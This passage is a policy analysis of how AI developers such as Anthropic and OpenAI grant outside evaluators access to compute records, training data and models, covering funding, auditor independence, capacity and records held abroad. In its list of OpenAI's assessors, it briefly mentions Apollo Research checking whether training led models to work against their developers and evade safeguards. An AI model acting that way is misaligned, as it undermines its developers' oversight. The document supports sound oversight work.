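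Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives this as a reason to show evaluators material it won't publish, so METR may well be able to see such records. But without the model's architecture, METR probably can't use the parameter method, which requires the number of active parameters, and would have to estimate training compute from the chips instead. The ban on customer data would presumably also cover any customer conversations that Anthropic used for training.

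Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Its list of what they may receive includes source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but each assessor gets only what its task requires. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the details:

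- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch it. It gets relevant training data and records of interventions during training.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample saved copies of the model and the answers the model wrote during training.
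- **Transluce** is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of these tasks includes checking how much compute a model took or whether a dataset is lawful and representative. Apollo and METR will see some training data, but they will use it as evidence about model behaviour.

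Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that access in the six-week project is not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman had promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

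Competing AI developers have already accepted a common evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, so it doesn't show that they would give the same evaluator access to their chip logs.

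| | Compute records | Training data | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand them | Can demand documentation, and probably samples | The Commission | The EU |
| California's registered auditors and verification organisations | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | The company | Usually the company |
| METR at Anthropic | As far as Anthropic's risk teams can see them, without model architecture | The same, without customer data | Anthropic | METR's donors |
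| OpenAI's four assessors | Not part of any task | Selected data for some tasks | OpenAI | Varies (Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing costs) |

### Secrets and evidence

Developers have good reasons to protect this information. A rival that learned a model's training compute and token count could use the 6ND formula to estimate the model's number of active parameters. A good data mix may also take hundreds of failed experiments to find. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could take such knowledge to competitors. Measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

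These secrets can also be evidence of risk. A regulator can't confirm that a model is below a threshold if the developer redacts the figures behind the total. But the regulator doesn't need to hold all of those figures. An auditor can examine them, the regulator can receive the total, and the public can learn whether the model is above the threshold.

For training data, this could mean a secure inspection room on the developer's premises, where the auditor searches the dataset using machines with no outside connection. The auditor leaves with only the agreed results, such as the number of matches with a list of known illegal images. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already provides for a secure on-site environment. Because the developer runs the room, the auditor would still have to check that the dataset is the one used in training.

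To measure compute, the auditor could receive the full log of jobs, trace a random sample back to invoices and code, and pass on only the totals. Even with a ban on auditors working at two companies at once, an audit firm could compare developers by keeping a separate team at each, giving all the teams the same conversion table and counting rules, and letting its head office see only their results.

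Publication rules can also limit what an auditor reports. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee mentioned a cluster that was missing from the chip records, an auditor under the same rule could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but might not be able to say what the statement was about.

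An auditor also needs to be able to return and request more data. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days but spent six there over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Missing records would be at least as serious in a compute audit, because a training run left out of the log would not be counted in the total.

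### Who pays, and who chooses

In California, verification organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

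METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It still depends on the companies in other ways. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of free AI computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators used those credits to run a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

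The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This suggests that control over access can matter more than fees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar objection to the November agreements, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate.

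An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less to fear from writing a harsh report. Auditors would probably be most independent if all large developers paid them through a common fund and the regulator assigned them. The EU already has part of this arrangement, since the Commission can appoint its own experts.

### How many audits are possible

Apollo's project, which took six people four months (24 person-months), gives a rough idea of the labour involved. A regulator with 40 qualified auditors has 480 person-months a year, enough for 20 projects of that size. That would be about enough for the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to focus on, but not for the hundreds that a low threshold might include. Based on the Hugging Face investigation, computing credits for 20 audits would cost about $8 million, which is small compared with the cost of training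 the models.

A team of six seems too small to review everything an AI company does. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Checking one model's compute total is a much narrower job, and six people with good logs might check several models in a year. A thorough audit of the training data would take longer.

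AI agents can do some of the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators, who relied on them heavily, found their judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers. Agents are safer for adding up chip-hours, which a person can easily check, than for deciding whether a strange document matters.

### When the records are abroad

The EU AI Act requires most developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the AI Office. The declared totals are available in Europe even if the chip logs are in Texas. The Office can demand the logs from the developer, and can ultimately restrict the model's sale. It has much less power over a foreign electricity supplier or data-centre owner, whose records would be the best check on the developer's.

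Another country's law may also prevent access. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. If that covers requests from the AI Office, a Chinese developer might have to either break Chinese law or pay a fine in Europe.

Auditors could avoid this by examining the records where they are and sending only the results abroad. Regulators would then have to trust each other's auditors. SB 813 partly provides for this by telling California to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already undergone to meet substantially similar requirements. But a shared audit would help only if the auditor recorded each kind of computation separately. Otherwise, a total prepared for California might leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission generally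 counts.
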